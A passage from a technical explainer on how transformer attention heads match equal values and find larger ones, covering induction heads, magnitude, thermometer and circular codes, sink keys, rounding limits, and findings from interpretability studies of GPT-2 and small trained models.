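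The eigenvalue test also cannot reliably tell equality from order. Whatever the code, using the same vectors as queries and keys gives a table with no negative eigenvalues. For the values 1 to 5, the magnitude code gives the table S(a, b) = ab/25, which has one positive eigenvalue and four zeros. This table passes the test even though every row peaks at 5. The token matching ratio would distinguish it from an equality lookup, because only the value 5 would be its own best match.

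### Matching and reproducing

To copy the attended token, the head needs both a match and an OV circuit that uses that token's vector to raise the probability of predicting that token. In the associative-memory account, this circuit is a second sum of outer products. Each product pairs a token's vector, as transformed by the head, with the vector the model uses to predict that token.

A head can copy tokens without attending to earlier occurrences of the current token. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads were copying, judging by the eigenvalues of their OV circuits. These heads instead attended to tokens that could plausibly come next, and raised the probability of those tokens.

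In language models, the two abilities usually develop together. Aoyama and colleagues found that a head's prefix-matching score and its direct contribution to the right prediction were highly correlated and rose at about the same time, while the model's overall copying accuracy improved slightly later. Still, attention alone doesn't fully measure an induction head. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces such heads back to the training examples that promote them, and its method worked less well when it used the prefix-matching score instead of the whole head's behaviour.

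### When one token is not enough

Suppose the sequence is A B C D B E A B. The current token, B, was followed earlier once by C and once by E. An induction head that matches one token gives C and E the same score and splits its attention between them. That split is right if only the latest token matters, because it reflects how often each continuation has occurred. But if the model is copying a passage, the A before the current B indicates that C should come next.

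The head can use this information by adding scores. If each position also holds a copy of the token two places back, the head can match the current token with the first copy and the preceding token with the second:

| Candidate | Token before it | Token two before it | Matches with A B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | A | 2 |
| E | B | D | 1 |

When a head compares k preceding tokens, the score is roughly the number of matches, so a complete match scores k and the best partial match scores k − 1. Each extra token needs its own part of the query and key vectors. If the combined vectors have length one, the gap between those two scores shrinks to 1/k, so matching four tokens instead of one can require a query vector four times as long to keep the same gap.

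Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, call this a k-th-order induction head, meaning one whose attention is highest exactly where the k preceding tokens equal the last k tokens of the sequence. The simplest construction has two layers and uses k heads in the first, with head j copying the token j places back. For S different symbols it needs vectors of (k + 2)S + k + 1 dimensions. Extra layers can replace the extra heads. The first layer combines each token with the one before it, the second combines those pairs with the pairs two places back, and so on, so each layer doubles the stretch of text that a position summarises. This takes log₂(k + 1) layers, rounded up, with one head each. For k = 8 that means four layers, and Rajaraman and colleagues prove that attention-only networks need at least that many, under an assumption about their attention patterns.

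Standard transformers need less depth. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that three layers with one head each are enough for any k if the network has feed-forward layers and layer normalisation (a rescaling of each vector). In their experiments, two-layer networks with one head per layer learned sequences in which the next symbol depended on the last four, and three-layer networks did so when it depended on the last eight, the largest number they tried. Aoyama and colleagues cite a 2025 result that two layers can be enough for any k.

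### Matching heads in trained language models

Larger models have many previous-token and induction heads, so the circuit is no longer a single pair of heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and with feed-forward networks. Song and colleagues looked for the same match in GPT-2 and several larger models. When they multiplied the matrices of the top-ranking heads of each type, the products again had large diagonals, unlike the products for randomly chosen heads.

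Song and colleagues then swapped query-key matrices among the induction heads, which changed the model's copying only slightly. Replacing them with matrices from other heads greatly reduced the probability of the correct token. So the induction heads appear to read the copies from a common subspace. In GPT-2, they estimated this subspace with 50 dimensions out of 768. When they restricted a quarter of all attention heads to those 50 dimensions, the model copied almost as well as before. When they removed those dimensions instead, copying mostly failed.

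GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so its matching code must have far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. Two random vectors in 50 dimensions would typically have an overlap of 0.14, and a token's closest competitor in the whole vocabulary would typically have an overlap of about 0.55. Most of these competitors are absent from any particular context.

Induction heads also matter for tasks that look less like copying. Llama2-70B solved 59% of a set of school maths problems. When Song and colleagues removed its 100 top-ranking induction heads, it solved 21%, compared with 52% when they removed 100 random heads.

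Some heads copy meanings instead of exact tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each. To isolate each head's effect, they transplanted its output alone into a run on a different prompt. Token induction heads made the next token more likely, while concept induction heads did the same for later parts of a word that spans several tokens. The concept heads tended to attend to the word's last token, which often carries the whole word's meaning.

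With its top token induction heads disabled, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate lists of words. When asked to repeat a sentence with 32 of these heads disabled, the model paraphrased it. Disabling the concept induction heads made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. The results for Pythia-6.9b, one of the four models, were less clear.

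This experiment distinguishes two kinds of copying more clearly than two kinds of matching. The prompts that identified the concept heads repeated the preceding random tokens exactly, so a head could locate the word by exact match alone. Translation is better evidence that some heads match by meaning, but the experiment doesn't isolate the dot products involved.

Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, studied matching heads in models that read a search query and a document together and judge whether the document is relevant. From the early to the middle layers, these heads paired occurrences of the same word in the two texts. In the last layers, they paired words with similar meanings in context. For most of these heads, the QK circuits gave high scores to very similar tokens and favoured attention from one text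 to the other. These heads match tokens directly, without the one-place shift of an induction head.

### Related words overlap

The associative-memory account assumes that different tokens have nearly orthogonal vectors, which *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes as a technical assumption common in theoretical work on transformers. The assumption fails in trained models, where related words have similar vectors. Bietti and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such learned structure. The problem remains with the diagonal found by Song and colleagues. If WR is a multiple of the identity, the score is a multiple of e_a · e_b, so any overlap between two tokens' vectors affects the score.

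Exact matching can still work when token vectors overlap, because the equal token scores highest if all the vectors have the same length. Suppose the context contains one exact match and one related word with an overlap of 0.8. If the head multiplies the dot products by 20, the score gap is 4, and the exact match gets 98% of their combined attention. With an overlap of 0.95, the gap is only 1 and the share falls to 73%. W can also remove some of the directions that related words share, so the tokens need to be nearly orthogonal only in the part of their vectors that the head uses.

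Overlap between token embeddings helps with some tasks. Song and colleagues gave models a list of lower-case words followed by the same words in capitals, so the models had to match "poppy" with "POPPY". Removing induction heads worsened performance at every model size they tested. If the token embeddings had all been orthogonal, the two spellings would have had nothing in common to match, unless earlier layers had already given them similar vectors.

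The evidence from trained models therefore supports same-value lookup more firmly than it supports near-orthogonal codes. The standard test repeats random tokens, and 50 random tokens will rarely include close relatives such as "cat" and "cats". A head that gives related words similar codes could score almost as well as one that keeps all words apart. Repeated sequences of closely related tokens would be a stricter test.

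## Three meanings of "larger", and what a magnitude code can do

A magnitude code by itself can do only one of the three lookups for larger values. It can find the largest value, using a single dimension, but it can't find all the values above the query's or the closest one above it, however long its vectors are.

### The largest value needs one dimension

Let the key of value b be the number b itself, and let every item send the same positive number s as its query. The score is then

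S(a, b) = s · b

Each increase of 1 in value raises the score by s, which multiplies the attention weight by exp(s). With s = 1, the items 3, 5, 8 and 9 get 0.2%, 1.3%, 26.5% and 72.0% of the weight. With s = 5, the 9 gets 99.3%.

Any increasing sequence of keys gives the same winner, even if the keys are unevenly spaced, but the smallest step then determines the worst-case gap. A negative s finds the smallest value instead of the largest.

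### Subtracting the query's value changes nothing

The obvious way to involve the query is to make the score proportional to how far b exceeds a. This takes two dimensions, with the query q_a = s(1, −a) and the key k_b = (b, 1):

S(a, b) = s(b − a)

This score is positive exactly when b is larger than a, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the sign has no effect. The term −sa is the same for every key and cancels, so for every query the attention weights are the same as with the score sb. With s = 1, the query value 9 puts 72% of its weight on the 9, which is not larger than itself.

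Other queries don't help as long as the keys lie on a line. With keys of the form (b, 1), a query (x, y) gives the score xb + y, and y cancels in the softmax because it is the same for every key. The slope x may depend on the query's value, but it only controls which end of the range gets the most weight and how sharply. A positive slope favours the largest item, a negative slope favours the smallest, and a zero slope spreads the weight evenly. For the query value 5, no slope gives 8 and 9 equal weight while excluding 3 and 5, and none gives 8 the most weight.

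### A sink key as a threshold

A sink key can restore the missing comparison with zero. It needs one extra dimension, in which only the sink has a nonzero key:

| Vector | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Query of value a | s | s(a + ½) |
| Key of value b | b | 0 |
| Sink key | 0 | 1 |

An item of value b scores sb and the sink scores s(a + ½), so the sink beats every value up to a and loses to every whole number above a. (Giving each item the score s(b − a − ½) and the sink a score of zero produces the same attention.)

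Take s = 12 and the context 3, 5, 8 and 9. For the query value 9, the sink gets 99.8% of the weight, which correctly indicates that nothing is larger. For the query value 5, the sink, the 3 and the 5 get almost no weight, but the 9 gets about 160,000 times as much as the 8 because their scores differ by 12. The head therefore finds the largest value, provided that value exceeds the query's. A later layer can use this to detect whether any larger item exists, but the head does not collect all the larger items.

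A smaller s doesn't solve the problem. The 9 gets at most twice as much weight as the 8 only if s is at most ln 2, or 0.69. At that slope, when the query value is 9, the sink gets only 47% of the weight, and most of the rest goes to the 9 and the 8, neither of which is larger than the query. A magnitude code has only one slope, which would have to be steep for a sharp threshold and shallow for equal sharing.

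### Equal scores from a thermometer code

Larger-than-query lookup works if the score jumps at the threshold and stays flat above it. A one-hot query and thermometer keys do this. For the values 1 to 5, the vectors are:

| Value | Query | Key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) |
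| 5 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |

The query for value a reads unit a + 1, which is on only in the keys of larger values. A query of 2 therefore gives the scores 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. A query of 5 gives all zeros, which softmax would turn into equal attention to every key, so this construction also needs a sink. An extra dimension can give the sink a score of ½ for every query.

Suppose the code has nine values, the head multiplies these scores by 12, and the context is again 3, 5, 8 and 9. For the query value 5, the items 8 and 9 each get 49.9% of the weight. For the query value 9, the sink gets 99.0%.

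The drawback is the number of dimensions. No query uses the first unit, so n values need n − 1 units, plus one dimension for the sink. A head can't use many fewer if all larger items must score exactly the same. Subtracting from each row of the score matrix the score that its larger items share leaves zeros to the right of the diagonal and, in every row but the last, a nonzero entry on the diagonal. The resulting matrix has rank at least n − 1, and the subtraction changes the rank by at most one, so the head needs at least n − 2 dimensions, or 998 for 1,000 values. With 64 dimensions, it could place a threshold at about every sixteenth value, but it couldn't distinguish values that fall between the same two thresholds.

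In terms of separation the thermometer code does better than the magnitude code. Its longest key has length √n, so keeping all keys within length one reduces the gap to 1/√n. For a hundred values that is 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the magnitude code. (The best margin for order over all codes is a separate calculation.)

The keys and queries can also swap codes. If the keys are one-hot and the query of value a has a 1 in every place above a, the scores are the same as before. The keys are then a near-orthogonal code with no order in it, and the order is entirely in the queries. So near-orthogonal keys allow a search for larger values, but they make it hard to compress. The random-sign vectors from the discussion of equality fit 1,000 values into 64 dimensions with a typical overlap of 1/8, and an equality lookup then needs only a slightly larger scale. But a query for the values above 500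 would be the sum of 500 such vectors. A wanted key would score 1 from its own vector, plus noise of about √500/8, or 2.8, from its overlaps with the others, which makes the lookup useless.

### Same code or different codes

If a head uses one code for both queries and keys, its score matrix is symmetric, so query value 3 gives key value 5 the same score as query value 5 gives key value 3. A head that finds larger values should match only the first pair. For this reason, Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Approximation of relation functions and attention mechanisms*, state that symmetric dot products can't represent order, and use two different codes for such relations. When all the vectors also have the same length, one shared code can only find equal values, because each query scores highest with its own vector.

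For attention, the rule has an exception when the vectors differ in length. Using the magnitude code on both sides gives S(a, b) = ab, which is symmetric and still finds the largest value. Using the thermometer code on both sides gives the number of units that are on in both vectors, which is the smaller of a and b. The query value 3 then gives the keys 1 to 5 the scores 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, so the head attends equally to all values that are *at least* as large as the query's. A symmetric table can do this because

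min(a, b) = a − max(a − b, 0)

and softmax ignores the first term, which depends only on the query. The remaining term is not symmetric. So what order requires is asymmetry in the part of the table that softmax doesn't ignore. Separate codes are the simpler way to get it, and they can exclude the equal value by shifting the query by one unit.

### Retrieval by preference order

Altabaa and Lafferty note that, for a finite set of values, any table of scores is the product of two codes, each with as many dimensions as the table's rank. In the thermometer construction, for example, the queries are one-hot and the keys are the columns of the desired table.

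They also prove a broader result about attention. Suppose that each query comes with a ranking of all possible items by relevance, with ties allowed. The proof that attention can retrieve the most relevant item in the context goes as follows:

1. If the ranking is continuous, a 1954 theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu turns it into a number, the item's utility u(q, x), which is higher for more relevant items.
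2. Two feed-forward networks, one for the query and one for the key, can approximate u(q, x) by a dot product with any desired accuracy.
3. If the best item's utility exceeds all others by at least η, and the approximation error is below η/4, the best item still leads by more than η/2. Multiplying the scores by β leaves the other n − 1 items with a combined weight of less than (n − 1) exp(−βη/2).

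A β proportional to log n / η is therefore enough. For the largest value, the utility is the value itself. Next-larger lookup among whole numbers also fits if the utility falls as the value rises above the query's and is much lower for values at or below it. Next-larger lookup on a continuous scale doesn't fit, because a number barely above the query's would rank first while the query's own value would rank near the bottom.

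The theorem covers retrieving one best item but not dividing attention among several, so it does not apply to looking up values larger than the query. Altabaa and Lafferty leave the full distribution of attention weights to future work.

The theorem also doesn't give the smallest number of dimensions that a ranking needs. For continuous inputs, the construction divides the input space into cells and gives each cell its own one-hot vector. For a single number divided into 1,000 cells, it uses a million threshold neurons and up to 1,000 query and key dimensions. It would use the same million neurons to find the largest value, which needs only one dimension and no neurons. The theorem doesn't limit the length of the vectors either, since the networks can absorb β. It shows that suitable codes exist, but not which requests need few dimensions, few neurons or short vectors.

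### A trained head that finds the maximum

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined in detail what small transformers learn when trained to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, each with a single 32-dimensional attention head and no feed-forward layers. On average, the models gave the right answer for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

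To see what determined where the heads attended, the researchers used singular value decomposition to split each score matrix into a sum of rank-one tables of decreasing size. The first table was about 620 times as large as the second, so the heads in effect used only one of their 32 scoring dimensions. This table was almost constant on the query side and increased steadily with the number on the key side, so the score was close to s · b. Because the query side hardly varied, the heads were clearly looking up the largest value, not comparing each number with the last one in the list, which supplies the query.

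After the usual division by √d, the score rose by 1.236 on average when the number rose by one. Each step therefore multiplied the attention weight by about 3.44. The hardest case for such a head is a list in which the three other numbers are all one below the maximum. The weight on the maximum is then

1 / (1 + 3 exp(−1.236)) ≈ 0.53

This is far below the earlier target of 99%, which would require a gap of 5.7. But it is enough if the OV circuit simply copies, because the maximum still gets more weight than the three copies of the smaller number combined. Gross and colleagues found that the OV circuit did copy. Attending to a number raised that number's output score more than any other's, except for numbers below about 7. Position had almost no influence, and removing the part of the scores that depended on it did not change the accuracy.

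If the list had a fifth number, also one below the maximum, the weight on the maximum would fall to 0.46 and a pure copying circuit would output the wrong number. So the slope is just steep enough for four items. This may be a coincidence, because four-item lists with three numbers one below the maximum make up only about 15 in a million possible inputs and so have little effect on training.

Even at this modest slope, the scores cover a large range, rising by 63 × 1.236, or about 78, between 0 and 63. Guaranteeing 99% of the weight in the hardest case would take a range of about 360.

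The study's main aim was to turn such explanations into formal guarantees, which also tests how complete the explanations are. Running the model on all 16.8 million inputs proves its full accuracy but takes a lot of computation. A much shorter proof that checked the QK and OV circuits separately guaranteed 95.3%. Still shorter proofs that relied more on the explanation guaranteed about 70%, and also using the low rank of the score matrix lowered this only to 67.5%. Most of the loss occurred because these proofs have to assume that all the small unexplained parts of the network combine in the most harmful way.

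### Maximum-finding in longer lists

A longer list contains more numbers besides the maximum, and the closest ones are closer to it. Suppose n numbers are spread evenly at random over a range, and the score rises by r from the bottom of the range to the top. About nx of the numbers lie within a fraction x of the range below the maximum. Adding up their exponentials gives the other numbers a combined weight of about n/r times that of the maximum. With r = 78 and four numbers, this is about 5%. With 4,096 numbers, the others get about 52 times as much weight as the maximum, which gets only 2% of the total. To keep the maximum's share constant, r has to grow in proportion to n. With a near-orthogonal code, the score gap only has to grow with the logarithm of n, because the gap doesn't depend on how close the values are.

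A head does better when the values come from a fixed set of integers, because a long list then repeats them and every copy of the maximum counts as correct. If every integer from 0 to 63 occurs equally often, a head with a slope of 1.236 gives the copies of 63 together about 71% of the weight, however long the list is. The weight on each copy still shrinks towards zero as the list grows, which *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* proved must happen when scores are bounded.

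That paper also tested maximum-finding directly. A single head, with feed-forward networks before and after it, learned to report a feature of the highest-priority item in sets of up to 16 items. Its accuracy then fell steadily on larger sets:

| Items in the set | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
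| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

The second row shows a remedy that magnifies the scores when attention looks too spread out. It helped only slightly.

Bounded scores also matter in full-sized models. The paper reports that in the heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the difference between the highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 and reached 14.8 on a program of about 4,000 tokens. With a difference of 5.7, no single token among 4,000 can get more than about 7% of the attention weight, though at 14.8 one token could still get over 99%.

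Magnifying the scores can only help if the right item already scores highest. To check whether it does, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained 20 networks of the same design on the same task and examined their scores. Within each class of item, the score rose with priority, but each class also had its own small offset, equivalent to 1.9 to 6.0 thousandths of the priority range. With 16 evenly spread items, neighbouring priorities are about 59 thousandths apart, so the offsets rarely matter. With 4,096 items, they are only 0.24 thousandths apart, and the network often ranks items by class instead of priority.

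When Mohsenvand took each network's single highest-scoring item as its answer, which removes the spreading, the answer was right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items. The offsets alone predicted each network's accuracy to within half a percentage point. His networks had performed up to 18.5 points worse than the published ones, so he uses them to identify the cause, not to estimate how often the original design fails.

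The offsets are a weakness of magnitude codes in particular, because such a code relies on one direction. Any other property of the items with a small component in that direction shifts the ranking. Mohsenvand avoids the problem with a different kind of layer, which compares items in pairs and counts how many others outrank each one. After training on sets of at most 16 items, the layer picked the wrong item in no more than 0.05% of cases, even when the sets held 16,384 items.

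A variant that he trained with soft counts fell to 42% at 4,096 items, but the same weights were almost perfect when he replaced the soft counts with exact ones. The comparisons in that network were therefore correct, and only the spreading caused errors. However, the exact layer keeps a vector for every pair of items, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of items.

### Greater-than in GPT-2

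A language model's output can also follow numerical order without any head comparing two numbers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 32. Over 10,000 prompts, the model gave years after the starting year an average of 81.7 percentage points more total probability than all other years.

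To find which parts of the network make the comparison, the researchers replaced the input to selected parts with the input they would have received if the starting year had ended in 01. A part that matters for the comparison then favours all years after 01, including many wrong ones. This method identified a group of attention heads in the middle and later layers, along with the last four feed-forward layers. When only this circuit received the real year and everything else received 01, the difference in probability was still 72.7 points. When the circuit received 01 and everything else received the real year, the difference fell to −36.6 points.

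At the end of the prompt, the heads attend to the digits of the starting year, and their output raises the probability of that *same* year, much as a copying head would. The feed-forward layers then make the comparison. Two of them raise the probability of exactly the years above the starting year, and the last one favours roughly the next 50 years. In the one layer that Hanna and colleagues studied closely, the combined output of the ten most important neurons roughly computes "greater than", though no single neuron does.

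The circuit therefore isn't an example of larger-than-query lookup. The context contains only one relevant number, and the larger numbers are possible outputs, which have no keys to attend to. The table of which years the feed-forward layers favour has the same triangular shape as the thermometer scores, but neurons produce it instead of a dot product between queries and keys. (Next-larger lookup does require heads to find larger numbers in the context, and sorting is the natural task in which to look for it.)

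It is also unclear whether the circuit depends on an ordered code. When the heads' outputs were projected onto their two main directions, the years lay in order along a curve. But removing these directions barely changed the model's behaviour, and removing the linear information about the year more thoroughly from the heads' outputs only reduced the difference from 81.7 to 64.7 points. The feed-forward layers could partly be using a memorised table of which years follow which. The model also used the circuit where it gives the wrong answer. Given the year something *ended* and prompted for the year it started, GPT-2 again predicted later years.

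Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, later used the circuit as one of three test cases for a method that splits heads and feed-forward layers into separate directions. They concluded that known circuits work mainly through a few directions within each part. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, used the circuit to test whether AI agents can rediscover published explanations, and warned that such explanations can be subjective or incomplete. In a different circuit, they found that a head earlier researchers had labelled a previous-token head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

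## Matching equal values with ordered codes: why neighbours blur

Attention can't find equal values with a magnitude code alone, because the largest key always scores highest. Adding a second dimension fixes this, but keys with values close to the query's then score almost as high as the key with the equal value.

### Adding a squared term

The fix is to subtract the square of the key's value. The query for a is (a, 1), the key for b is (2b, −b²), and their dot product is

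S(a, b) = 2ab − b² = a² − (a − b)²

The term a² depends only on the query, so it doesn't affect the softmax. The rest of the score is the negative squared distance between the two values, so the score is highest at b = a. For the query value 3, the keys 1 to 5 get scores of 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. Yang and colleagues call this method quadratic maximization and credit it to Barceló and colleagues, who used it in 2024 to look up positions in a sequence.

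The equal item leads its neighbours by 1 and items two away by 4. The weights fall off so quickly that only the two neighbours matter much. If every value is in the context once, multiplying the scores by 5.3 gives the equal item 99% of the weight, however many values there are. (If the context contains many copies of a neighbouring value, this factor has to grow with the logarithm of their number.)

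These vectors have only two dimensions, but they are long. For n values, the query's length reaches about n and the key's about n². Scaling both down to a maximum length of one would leave a gap of only about 1/n³ between the scores of the matching key and its nearest neighbours. Storing the fractions a/n and b/n gives a larger gap. The query (a/n, 1) is then at most √2 long and the key (2b/n, −b²/n²) at most √5, and the matching key outscores its nearest neighbours by 1/n². Scaling these vectors to a maximum length of one reduces the gap to about 0.32/n². Centring the values around zero makes it up to five times larger, but it still shrinks in proportion to 1/n².

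For 1,000 values, the uncentred version has a gap of about 0.0000003, so it needs a scale of about 17 million to put 99% of the weight on the matching value, compared with about 12.8 for the random-sign code in 64 dimensions.

### Values on a circle

Another way to keep the vectors short is to place the values around a circle. Value a gets the angle 2πa/n and the vector (cos(2πa/n), sin(2πa/n)), which the head uses as both query and key. The score depends only on the difference between the two angles:

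S(a, b) = cos(2π(a − b)/n)

All these vectors have length one, so the equal value scores highest. The largest value ends up next to the smallest, but this doesn't interfere with matching equal values. With n values, the equal value outscores its nearest neighbours by 1 − cos(2π/n), or roughly 20/n², which is 0.008 for 50 values and 0.00002 for 1,000. To put 99% of the weight on the equal item when all the values are present, the head must multiply the scores by about 670 for 50 values and 268,000 for 1,000.

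With a smaller scale, the attention spreads over the neighbours. If the head uses the circle for 1,000 values with a scale of 12.8, which was enough for random signs, the equal item gets about 0.9% of the weight. The rest forms a bell-shaped bump around it with a standard deviation of about 45 values. The equal item still has the highest score, but the head mostly returns an average over nearby values, so the ordered code blurs equality.

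The score gap grows roughly with the square of the distance between values, so if all the values in the context are at least 10 apart, separating them takes about a hundredth of the scale needed for values 1 apart. A context of a few widely spaced numbers may therefore cause no trouble.

Ordered codes also behave differently when no item matches, because the query then finds the nearest value. In the context 3, 5, 8 and 9, a query for 6 finds the 5. To find only exact matches, the head needs a sink key that scores below an exact match and above a neighbour. On a circle of 1,000 values, the sink's score would have to lie between 0.99998 and 1.

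### What rounding does

A head can enlarge small gaps by making its queries longer, but this doesn't help if rounding has already changed the keys. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in large models, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 8,192 and 16,384 it can represent only multiples of 64. Take the squared-term code with the query value 100, and round only the squares:

| Key value | Square | Stored square | Exact score | Score after rounding |
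|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 9,801 | 9,792 | 9,999 | 10,008 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9,984 | 10,000 | 10,016 |
| 101 | 10,201 | 10,176 | 9,999 | 10,024 |

The head now prefers 101 to 100, and a longer query would only increase the lead of the wrong key.

Scores near n² that differ by 1 have a relative difference of 1/n², so telling them apart takes about 2 log₂ n binary digits. For 1,000 values that is 20 digits, which fits in the 24 digits of the standard 32-bit format but not in either common 16-bit format. The head could also store the part that rounding removes in an extra dimension. For example, it could store 10,000 as 9,984 in one entry and 16 in another, and bfloat16 represents both exactly.

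Extra dimensions can therefore make up for missing digits. The random-sign code is the extreme case, since each entry needs only one binary digit and changing a few entries barely affects the score.

Yang and colleagues point out that rounding can also help. If the score gap is so large that the unwanted items' exponentials round to zero, softmax gives the best match a weight of exactly 1. In half precision, the other common 16-bit format, exp(−18) already rounds to zero. But this rounding happens after the scores are computed, so it can't restore an order that was lost in the keys.

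### How theoretical constructions avoid the problem

Researchers who build transformers by hand often use ordered codes anyway. Yang and colleagues compare several ways to look up one of N positions. The squared-term code needs the same few dimensions for any N, unlike one-hot and near-orthogonal codes.

Many constructions avoid the need for a large scale by assuming hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring items, however small their lead. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) makes this assumption in proving that transformers can solve more problems when they may write more intermediate steps. Its construction stores position i as the number i and lets the number of binary digits grow with the logarithm of the total sequence length. This growth rate suits an ordered code, since separating scores that differ by 1/n² takes about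 2 log₂ n digits.

For one equality test, Le and colleagues don't use attention at all. A feed-forward layer can compare two whole numbers c and t by computing

max(0, c − t − 1) − 2 max(0, c − t) + max(0, c − t + 1)

The result is 1 if the numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. The test is exact, but it requires both numbers to be in the same item's vector already, so it can't search the context for a match.

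Constructions that keep ordinary softmax need another way to make the gap large enough. According to Yang and colleagues, some add the cube of the position to the position vectors. Higher powers let the scores grow quickly with sequence length, so attention stays on a single item.

Layer normalisation offers another approach. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the vector also contains the negative of each entry, the average is already zero, and the operation only changes the vector's length. All vectors then have the same length, which we can take to be one, and for two such vectors u and v

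u · v = 1 − ½ |u − v|²

The closest key therefore has the highest score. Without a correction, a key could score highest merely because it is long. The squared term subtracts the effect of the key's length, and layer normalisation makes all keys the same length.

One construction, which Yang and colleagues call the layernorm hash, stores the number x by normalising (x, 1, −x, −1). Multiplying all four entries by the same positive factor doesn't change the result. A head that averages over i items can often compute only x/i and 1/i, so normalising the entries built from these removes the i. Standard layer normalisation acts on an item's whole vector, so the construction needs an extra matrix to isolate the four entries first.

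The hash maps the number line onto an arc, where large numbers crowd together. The angle between x and x + 1 is about 1/x², so with vectors of length one, the gap between their scores is about 1/(2x⁴). The gap is 0.00004 for 10 and 11, and about 5 × 10⁻¹³ for 1,000 and 1,001, which is far smaller than the gap on an evenly spaced circle.

Rajaraman and colleagues use layer normalisation in their three-layer construction for matching the last k symbols. The first layer adds up the one-hot vectors of those symbols with weights proportional to 1, 3, 9, ..., 3^(k−1), like the digits of a number. After normalisation, the vectors of two different histories are at least 3^(−k) apart. By the formula above, their dot product is therefore at least ½ · 9^(−k) below 1, which is about 0.00000001 for k = 8. The two-layer construction has a gap of 1/8 but needs many more dimensions.

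The proof lets the scale grow without limit, and Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that the weights need a number of bits proportional to k plus the logarithm of the sequence length. Their trained networks succeed at k = 8, but that doesn't show that they learned such a tightly packed code.

### Adding frequencies

Many codes lie between the circle and the near-orthogonal code. At frequency f, the values go around a circle f times as they run from 1 to n. At frequency 2, neighbours are twice as far apart as at frequency 1, but values half the range apart coincide. Using both frequencies separates neighbours better than frequency 1 alone and keeps all the values distinct.

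A code with the frequencies 1 to F has 2F dimensions. Dividing by √F keeps the vectors at length one, and the score becomes

S(a, b) = (1/F) × [cos(2π(a − b)/n) + cos(4π(a − b)/n) + … + cos(2πF(a − b)/n)]

The cosines all equal 1 when a = b and increasingly cancel as the values move apart. The score first reaches zero at a distance of n/(2(F + 1)), so every added frequency narrows the bump. For 50 values, all present in the context once, the costs are:

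| Frequencies | Dimensions | Zero overlap at distance | Gap to a neighbour | Scale for 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12.5 | 0.008 | 671 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.3 | 0.020 | 269 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.2 | 0.085 | 62 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.3 | 0.28 | 19 |
| 24 | 48 | 1 | 1 | 8.3 |

With 24 frequencies, any two different values have an overlap of either 0 or −1/24, so the code is nearly orthogonal. It uses almost as many dimensions as a one-hot code, which has one per value.

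The choice of frequencies matters as much as their number. With 1,000 values and 64 dimensions, the 32 lowest frequencies give neighbours a gap of only 0.007, which requires a scale of about 750. The position vectors of the original 2017 transformer use a wider range of frequencies, from one radian per position down to about a ten-thousandth of a radian. In 64 dimensions, they give neighbours a gap of 0.034 regardless of the number of positions, so a scale of about 156 is enough for the same 1,000 values.

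Thirty-two frequencies chosen at random would typically do about as well as random signs, with a scale of around 13. But the score would no longer fall smoothly with distance, and neighbours would be no more alike than distant values. So a code built entirely from circles can lose its order if its frequencies are scattered enough.

### When overlap helps

Overlap between neighbouring codes is useful when the query's value is only an estimate. Suppose the true value is 43 and the network estimates 42. With near-orthogonal codes, the key for 43 gets no useful score. With 50 values and five low frequencies, it gets 92% of the full score, and a key three values away from the estimate gets about a third.

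Ordered codes also make it easy to match at a fixed offset, such as finding a value five above the query's. On a circle, the query matrix rotates every query by the angle of five steps, and the score becomes cos(2π(a + 5 − b)/n), which peaks at b = a + 5. With several frequencies, the matrix rotates each circle by its own five-step angle. With the squared-term code, the matrix replaces the query (a, 1) with (a + 5, 1), which is also linear.

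The same small matrix works for every value, whereas a head that uses random vectors has to store the pairs in its weights. Also, an ordered code finds values near the target if the target is missing.

### Counting the characters in a line

Both uses of overlap occur in a trained language model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, with no direct information about how many characters each contains. It has to estimate the current line's length in characters, compare it with the width of the earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit.

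The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model was predicting line breaks in the right places with high probability.

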